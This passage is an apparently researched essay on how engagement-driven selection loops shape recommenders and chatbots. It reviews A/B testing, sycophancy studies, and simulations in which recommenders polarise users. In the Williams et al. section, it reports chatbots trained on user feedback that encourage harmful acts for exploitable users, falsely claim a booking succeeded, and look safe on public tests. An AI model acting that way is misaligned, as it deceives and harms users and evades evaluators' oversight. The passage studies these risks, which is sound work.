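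Most of the results are relative changes. Chai reports a 12% improvement in retention but no absolute rates, so retention could have risen from 50% to 56% or from 5% to 5.6%. Nie and colleagues likewise report only relative increases in breadth and depth. In the Meta AI study, the researchers removed the numbers from the chart behind the 0.95 correlation, but they give the rates of hearts per reply in an appendix. From these, the 28% rise works out to about one more heart per 3,600 replies.

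The error margins also cover only some of the uncertainty. Two training runs with identical settings can produce somewhat different chatbots, and the Meta AI study tested only one version at each weight. Part of any difference between the versions may therefore come from random variation between training runs, which adding users to the A/B test would not remove.

All the authors either worked for the companies or wrote with people who did, and the companies chose which experiments to publish. This is a reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, but much less reason to doubt the reported failures. Meta had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that its chatbot said goodbye to people who wanted to talk, or that version 12 made its characters less engaging. Chai released its models along with anonymised conversations, so outsiders can retrain its reward models, but they can't repeat the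 A/B tests.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

None of these company studies measured sycophancy. We can expect engagement training to increase it only if we have evidence that users prefer sycophantic answers. The best evidence comes from a preprint by a group at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone they knew and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for half the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

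People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence 8% more and its moral character 9% more. Another 804 people read a written dilemma and a single reply. The differences in quality ratings and willingness to reuse were the same in this group, and the difference in both kinds of trust was 6%.

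Like helpfulness scores, ratings on a seven-point scale have no natural zero, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The reported confidence intervals allow a rough conversion to a probability. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the sycophantic group would rate the answers higher than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. This preference is weak in any one comparison, but a reward model could easily learn it from millions of them.

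The comparison favours sycophancy because the other chatbot treated the participant's behaviour as morally unacceptable for eight rounds. That will annoy many people, including some who would have welcomed a balanced answer. The experiment therefore measures how much people prefer approval to condemnation, and their preference for approval over fair advice is probably smaller. After one conversation, participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody observed whether they came back.

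The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds a third experiment, which brings the total to 2,405 people. The researchers also gave eleven ordinary chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their disputes. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

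In the three experiments, participants who got sycophantic answers rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than those who got critical answers. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The smallest effects came from the live conversations about real conflicts, which are closest to ordinary use, but these effects also depend on the comparison with a critical chatbot.

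In the added experiment, whether participants were told that a reply came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference to how far it changed their judgement of the dispute. The effects were stronger among those who saw the adviser as objective.

In the live conversations, people called the sycophantic chatbot fair, honest or free from bias about as often as they did the critical one. Users who mistake a chatbot's approval for impartial advice have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

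## Do longer-term metrics prevent the drift?

If users tire of a chatbot's praise after a few months, a company might avoid sycophancy by waiting longer before it judges a new version, or by measuring something closer to what users value. Much of the work on remedies takes this approach, which keeps the selection loop but changes the score.

### How a change can win in week one and lose over a year

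Large platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper summarises a day of discussion among 18 people, including staff from seven platforms. A test that short measures immediate effects in full but only the beginning of slow ones.

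Suppose a change raises use by $a$ at once, and users then gradually react against it until the reaction has cut use by $b$. If the reaction slows as it nears its limit, the lift after $t$ days is

$$\text{lift}(t) = a - b\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $\tau$ is the time by which 63% of the reaction has happened. Take $a$ = 2%, $b$ = 3% and $\tau$ = 60 days. The average lift in the first week is 1.8%, which would count as an excellent result at Bing or Airbnb. The lift reaches zero after 66 days and eventually settles at −1%. Over the whole first year it averages −0.5%. A change with the opposite signs would lose in week one and win over the year, so a team that went by the first week would launch the wrong one.

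### Google's users learned to ignore adverts

Google's search advertising group has measured this kind of reaction. People who see many poor adverts become less likely to click on any advert, which the group calls "ads blindness". Good adverts make people more likely to click.

Running an A/B test for longer didn't isolate this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the direct effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates, and these variations can easily hide a small change in users' habits. They instead showed one set of users the new version for months and another set the old one, then gave both the same version. Any remaining difference must come from what the first set learned.

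That method gives no results until the end, so the group added a second one. They showed the new version to a fixed set of browsers every day, and to a different random set each day, drawn from browsers that otherwise saw the old version. Both sets saw the same adverts on a given day, but only the users in the fixed set had had time to learn.

For example, suppose a new version shows 5% more adverts, and users who have just been switched to it make 5% more advert clicks in total. After three months, users who have had it throughout click on each advert 6% less often than users who have just been switched. Their total clicks are then 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 of the original, so a 5% gain has become a 1.3% loss.

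Google's studies usually lasted about three months. In ten studies that varied the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, roughly following the formula above. Because of such results, Google cut the number of adverts in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for the business, and acknowledge that short tests might have supported showing more adverts.

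The metric worked here because users who disliked the adverts clicked less, which eventually cost Google money. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that users learned to click more or less depending on how relevant the adverts were and how good the linked pages were. Users who enjoy flattery don't cut back in this way, so a similar metric would not alert a company to the problem.

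### Reversals at Facebook and YouTube

Facebook ran a much longer test on the quality of its feed. It gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer of the terms that demote low-quality posts. The terms that mattered most concerned clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry adverts. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users, though Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the drop. A one-month test would have favoured removing the terms.

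YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that its software classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A team that went by the three-week result would have had a strong reason to abandon the change, since the lifts that Wang and colleagues' agents later achieved at YouTube were at most 0.08%.

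Part of the problem with notifications was that Instagram had chosen which ones to send by predicting whether the user would click. Someone who was about to open the app anyway may click on a notification, which then gets credit for a visit it didn't cause. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much difference each notification makes. Instagram used it to send far fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that demoting repetitive notifications reduced the number further, and that the click-through rate rose. The higher rate is weak evidence of benefit, since dropping notifications that people ignore raises it automatically.

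These cases show that a short test can indicate a gain when the long-term effect is a loss, or the reverse, but they don't show how often this happens. Companies also have more reason to publicise restraint that worked than restraint that drove users away.

Longer tests don't generally count against engagement ranking either. When Facebook gave some users a feed that was closer to chronological order, their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling. In the 2020 election experiments, a similar change cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons also used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the results don't show that engagement alone keeps people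 coming back, but they suggest that a company selecting for long-term use would keep most of its engagement ranking.

### What a year-long test costs

If each winner becomes the baseline for the next test, one-week tests allow 52 rounds a year and three-month tests allow four. A company can run many long tests at once, but it still has to wait for their results before building on them.

Holdout groups, whose users stay on the old version throughout, avoid much of this delay. Facebook keeps one alongside the thousands of A/B tests it runs each day, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis). *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms run such comparisons continuously for at least 12 months at a time, publish the results and submit them to an independent audit.

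Such a rule would let people outside the company see drift, but not which change to undo. If twenty launches together make people use the product 1% less, finding out which launches were responsible could take twenty more long tests. Teams would also still decide on each launch after a week or two, so selection would still depend on short-term effects, and the damage would show up in the holdout only later.

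Google partly got round this by using its long studies to build a model that predicts long-term effects from early measurements, which helped it judge new changes without waiting. But each three-month study supplied only one data point, and Google found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the adverts. Selecting changes by their predicted long-term value also brings back the risk of overoptimisation.

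### Does coming back show that a product is good?

Most long tests measure retention or total use, and there is a good argument for this. A misleading title can win a click, but someone who still uses a product after a year has had hundreds of chances to stop. Moehring and colleagues count long-term retention and survey answers among the clear signals of what users want, and class clicks, likes and watch time as ambiguous. OpenAI gave much the same reason for tracking whether people return to ChatGPT. Chai's thirty-day test offers some support, since training a chatbot to keep people talking improved retention less than training it to avoid replies they would reject.

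Retention is an imperfect safeguard because people also return to things they regret. Moehring and colleagues borrow the example of a party guest who is trying to eat more healthily but finishes a whole bowl of crisps. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it. Retention was one of TikTok's two key metrics, along with time spent. Frequent returns also helped version HH of GPT-4o win its tests.

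Lengthening the test can even make this worse. Imagine a companion chatbot that people use on an average of 10 days a month. A new version is slightly less useful, so at first everyone uses it on 9.5 days, a fall of 5%. Over several months, though, 5% of users become dependent on it and start to use it on 28 days. The average is now

$$0.95 \times 9.5 + 0.05 \times 28 = 10.4$$

which is a rise of 4%. A week-long test would have rejected this version, but a year-long test would approve it, because dependence takes time to develop. Longer tests give more weight to whatever builds up slowly, whether that is annoyance, trust or a compulsion.

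Looking beyond the average would help in this case, since a small group supplies the entire increase. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than among users on average. But a company can't tell dependence from benefit using usage logs alone. It would have to ask users or study how they are doing, because some of the people who talk to a chatbot on 28 days a month may be getting help they can't find elsewhere.

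### Asking people what they want

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about particular items, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few users see or answer these questions, so companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as YouTube does for its videos. These predictions work like a reward model's scores and have the same weaknesses.

One platform reported that its predictions of users' answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the answers users gave. If both follow a normal distribution, posts that score one standard deviation above average on the prediction will average only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean in users' answers. Such weak predictions can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when it ranked political posts, and views of misinformation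 fell by 12%.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. People seldom rate anything below four out of five for being worth their time, so that question doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones. They also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Staff can try out wordings until they find one that agrees with a quality score they already trust, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with misinformation. Choosing the wording this way makes the survey less independent than it looks, but it also lets people who have foreseen a harm include it in the score.

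Quality ratings rely more openly on this kind of foresight. Paid raters or software score each item for traits such as informativeness or toxicity, regardless of who sees it. Workshop participants generally thought that using many of these scores in ranking increased long-term retention. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

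Users can tell a platform what they want without a survey, through controls such as "see less like this", but on most platforms only a few per cent use them. Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. Complaints from the few who do respond can still be useful. When Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict which posts others would dislike, the prevalence of viral inflammatory material fell by 8–10%.

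Broader survey questions about satisfaction or well-being come closest to measuring what most people care about, but the answers hardly change when the ranking does. After Facebook switched to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between those who got the new ranking and those who had kept the old one for six months. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%.

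Effects on survey measures of well-being are usually below 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 at three standard errors would take about 180,000 answers from each group. If 2% of people answer, the company must ask 9 million people in each group for every change it tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that only the largest platforms can detect such small effects. A selection loop can't act on an effect that is indistinguishable from noise, so well-being is unlikely to decide an ordinary launch.

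### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how different a feed would be if it followed stated preferences. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

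The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological list, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

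Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list. Both lists depend on whom people follow, so their choice of accounts doesn't explain the extra anger.

Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had seen. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets from the other side appeared. Ranking on stated preferences would therefore reduce one kind of drift but might start another, towards feeds in which everyone agrees with the reader. The researchers avoided much of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which meant adding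 a goal of their own.

The simulation probably makes stated preferences look easier to use than they are, because it sorted tweets by people's actual answers, most of which a platform would have to predict. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which engagement ranking had already picked. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that readers would welcome.

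### Trials of other rankings

Researchers have since tested alternatives on people's real feeds. The largest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), involved 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. About 2,700 kept their ordinary feeds, while a browser extension gave the others one of five new rankings. The first promoted constructive posts, and the second also demoted toxic ones. The third added news from credible sources, the fourth added posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth favoured political posts likely to interest both parties' supporters.

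Together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is about as much as the gap grew in two and a half years, on average, in the United States. A shorter trial on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed how many hostile posts 1,256 people saw, which moved their feelings about the other party by two points in ten days.

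Engagement changed little. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Companies therefore can't assume that their current ranking keeps people on the site as long as possible, or that every change that benefits society must reduce use.

However, users reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups shown extra news or posts that defied stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without making reported experiences significantly worse. None of the rankings detectably affected well-being or knowledge of the news. The effect on polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations, and the study had ten main outcomes, so chance could explain it, although the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction.

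A two-month trial on Bluesky found that a more varied feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people enjoyed the feed as much as before, according to Northwestern University (2026). The feed changed what people saw more than how they behaved, and Bluesky's users lean left.

Stray and colleagues tested rankings that were each designed in advance to produce a particular effect. Their trial therefore can't show what would happen if a platform added a score for "constructive" posts to its formula and then ran weekly tests and retraining on that score for years. They expect larger benefits from such a launch, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. Some probably would, but others would learn which phrases the software wrongly scores as compassionate, much as YouTube creators learned to make videos just over ten minutes long.

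## Can a loop without a planner learn to change its users?

A feed can get more clicks by finding items that suit its users better, or by changing the users so that they click more readily on what it already has. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, claims in his book *Human Compatible* that a system built to maximise clicks will change its users. He writes, "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and calls his claim that such a system will change its users "pretty bold and surprising".

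Suppose a user wants politics on half of all days and cooking on the other half, and the feed shows her one item a day with no information about which she wants that day. She clicks half the time, whatever it shows. If she comes to want politics on 90% of days, a feed that shows only politics gets a click on 90% of days, although the ranking is no better than before.

Now suppose the change takes ten days of alarming political items, which she clicks on only 30% of the time. The feed loses two clicks over those ten days and then gains 0.4 clicks a day, so it recovers the loss in five more days.

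A ranking model that only predicts the next response would never make that investment. On each of the ten days it predicts a 50% chance of a click on an ordinary item and 30% on an alarming one, so it ranks the ordinary item higher. Its training doesn't reward the investment either, because the error on each logged item depends only on the response to that item. In their slides for *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) quote Russell's comparison of the algorithm to "any rational entity" that modifies its environment, here the user's mind, to maximise its reward. The comparison suits a system that weighs rewards over many steps much better than it suits a next-click predictor. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that recommenders have traditionally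 been short-sighted, but that a growing number, including YouTube's, use reinforcement learning to pursue long-term engagement.

A short-sighted model can still change people by accident. If the item a user is most likely to click today also narrows her tastes, the model will show it and her tastes will narrow. But the model won't show her an item she is less likely to click today in order to change her.

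Selection among whole versions of a product could favour versions that change their users, even if the ranking model inside each one optimises only for short-term results. An A/B test usually leaves each user with one version for a week or more. If a version happens to make its users more predictable, any extra clicks this produces later in the test count towards its score, and the company is more likely to keep it. This can happen without anyone noticing why the version won.

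### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of this idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a change "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked whether a different training procedure could reveal it.

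In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made the round before.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, which trained the learner only on its immediate reward. It should have learned to defect, and it almost always did.

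They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of rounds, it compares the learners' latest rewards and replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, then repeats the cycle. The training inside each learner still counted only the immediate reward. Yet in large populations the learners often came to cooperate, as they would if training had also counted the next round's reward.

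A little algebra shows how this can happen. If a learner cooperates with probability $p$ in every round, it also cooperated in the previous round with probability $p$, so its average reward is

$$p - 0.5p - 0.5 = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

A learner with $p = 0.9$ averages −0.05, and one with $p = 0.1$ averages −0.45. Training within each learner lowers $p$ because every act of cooperation loses half a point, but the outer loop raises it because cooperative learners score higher and leave more copies. This is the covariance in Price's equation again, with cooperation as the trait. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and when comparisons were more frequent, which gives the outer loop more chances to copy one.

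The learners sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round, so the outer loop's longer view can't fully explain the cooperation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it benefits from its own earlier move. This correlation can mislead even a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With $\gamma$ set to zero, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, so training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

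Another of their tests comes closer to Russell's claim. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error, but it reduces total error in the long run if the other number's variance is greater than 0.25. Learners with ordinary training hardly ever guessed above 0.5, while those in large populations under the outer loop often did.

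### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the rival that takes its place, so cooperation no longer improves its relative score. In both tests, context swapping reduced the behaviour almost to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

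Google's advertising group did something similar for a different purpose when it showed a new version to a fresh random set of browsers each day. A version judged only on such users would get little credit for changing them. In ordinary A/B tests, people stay on one version, so it does get credit for changing them. It gets more in longer tests, which help to catch annoyance that builds slowly.

Context swapping worked much less well in a simulated news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. With 20 recommenders under the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but the users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted sooner. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining users were usually of a single type.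 A recommender's accuracy can rise because it predicts its users better or because users who are hard to predict leave.

The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. Below that, it caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues also built the users' changes into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can speed up such changes but does not measure how easily real people change.

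Product teams run a much weaker outer loop than this one. An A/B test often compares only two versions, and it may end before a change in someone's tastes affects the metric. YouTube's experiment-running agents come closer to selecting from a large population of versions. So selection can close the gap in Russell's argument in principle, but these tests don't measure how much of it real companies close.

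### Recommenders that count future clicks

In other simulations, the recommender is trained to increase later clicks as well as immediate ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used Q-learning to recommend 30 political posts in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Every post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

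Showing this user only left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average. If three right-wing posts raised the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post from 40% to 75%, showing those three first and left-wing posts afterwards would bring between 20 and 21 clicks.

The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of a session showing left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. In the next quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, though they were unlikely to click on them, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users whose click rates hadn't appeared in training. Centrists didn't respond to this treatment in the simulation, and the recommender only showed them centrist posts.

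The recommender had no representation of anyone's opinions. It recorded only how many posts of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked. It falls somewhere between blind selection and planning, because it chose posts to get later clicks but had no model of what would cause them.

Polarising users was also hardly necessary for earning these rewards. A crude alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the session, then only posts from the best-performing source, earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A company that looked only at clicks would have little reason to prefer either system, although they treat users very differently.

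Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with a long-horizon one in a simulation where users with certain tastes chose less randomly and so were easier to satisfy. They measured how much engagement each recommender produced, and how well the items users picked matched both their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
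|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the two other scores to the reward removed most of the shift and lost some engagement.

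This remedy requires a forecast of how people's tastes will change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this from logs of what simulated users had seen and chosen, without access to the rules governing those users. A recommender trained with the forecasts scored nearly as well overall as one trained with the true rules. Real logs would be harder to use, because nobody can check an inferred taste against the truth. Kasirzadeh and Evans also raise a difficulty of principle with similar proposals. If someone freely develops an interest in politics, a system anchored to their earlier tastes will serve them badly.

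Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on the incentive to shift tastes. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Both simulations are good evidence that reinforcement learning will exploit a user's changeable tastes if doing so increases its reward and the system can discover how. Whether it would increase reward on a real platform depends on how people respond, which the researchers had to assume.

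### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a ranked list does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The next round used the updated chatbot.

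The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and were of four kinds: users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked for advice about a risky choice, or asked for its opinion on politics. The training used a lookahead of at most two turns, and new behaviour could come only from random variation in the chatbot's replies.

When all the users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users wanted approval for them. It agreed with political views, however extreme, and left out the dangers when people asked whether to try something harmful. The booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.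 Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, such as by mentioning the weather in New York.

Few people would reward all of this, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with exploitable users in the minority. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the background information made exploitable users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description.

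A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose exploitable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of encouraging replies and 70% of honest ones. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average approval of 69.2%, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving encouragement only to the exploitable 2% and honest advice to the rest gets 70.4%. Because the chatbot can tell the groups apart, the majority's disapproval doesn't protect the minority. In an A/B test, the change would look like an ordinary relative lift of 1.7%.

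Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem either, because the chatbot's scores often stayed the same after training on feedback. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. A test can detect the behaviour only if it includes the cues that trigger it, and a general set of prompts may not include them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the total in one case. This hardly reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved scores on the public tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter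 stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it began discouraging people from booking instead, which was harder for the judge to detect.

The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including a larger one with 27 billion parameters. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues picked situations in which they expected trouble. They concede that the feedback on risky choices was unrealistic, because simulated users who made the harmful choice had a good time and then rated the chatbot more highly. They cite in support an experiment in which Wen and colleagues observed related effects with human annotators in lower-stakes tasks. The evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users is therefore fairly good,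 but it doesn't show how many real users would reward the chatbot for doing so.

Real chatbots meet the main conditions. OpenAI has trained on thumbs-ups, and ChatGPT's memory can store personal details that distinguish one user from another. That doesn't mean GPT-4o learned to target anyone. Its flattery in April 2025 was so general that people noticed within days, whereas behaviour aimed at 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Meta relies on annotators for its character chatbots, which offers some protection because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator and can't adapt to one person's weaknesses.

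### Does ranking change what people think?

For feeds, the best evidence about real people comes from experiments on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. They assigned the feeds at random, without X's help, and 4,965 people finished the study. Before the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default.

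Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all these attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, there is about a 53% chance that a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who stayed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

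Moving people off the ranked feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who returned to the chronological feed would still follow those accounts and see their posts. This may help explain why the 2020 Facebook experiments, which removed the ranking, found so little effect on attitudes.

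However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may react differently from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The group was also fairly small (1,206 people).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a ten-day trial on X in 2024, found a change in hostility between the parties. The researchers designed a ranking that moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. According to Northeastern University, they changed only the order of posts. Moving the hostile posts up made people feel colder towards the other party, and moving them down made people feel warmer by about the same amount. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*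 reports that the researchers compared the effect to a change that usually takes about three years in the United States.

Ranking can therefore change attitudes, at least on X, but that doesn't show that the loop selected for this effect. It would have done so if the change in attitudes itself raised the metric and X's ranking survived partly for that reason. The shift might instead be a side effect of showing popular posts. The average post in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed, and posts by news organisations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

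The company could also have intended the shift. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different ownership, so Musk's preferences can't easily explain all of it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise way to separate these cases. A recommender exploits its influence over users if the same learning process would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world. A real platform might approximate it by developing one ranking through tests that reassign users every day and another through ordinary tests, then comparing what the two recommend. The experiments on X can't show whether its ranking exploits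 its influence in this sense, because each compared finished rankings. They also didn't report whether people's clicks became easier to predict, which is what Russell's claim is about.

### Whose goal is it?

Researchers also disagree about how to describe a loop that does change its users. One view is that it is harmful optimisation without an agent, and the cooperation game is the best example supporting that view. Each learner trains on its immediate reward, and the outer loop only compares scores that learners have already earned. No part of the system represents the future, yet the system as a whole gives up points now for points later. Inspecting a learner's training objective would reveal no term for future reward, and a developer who had trained every learner only on immediate reward might wrongly consider the problem solved.

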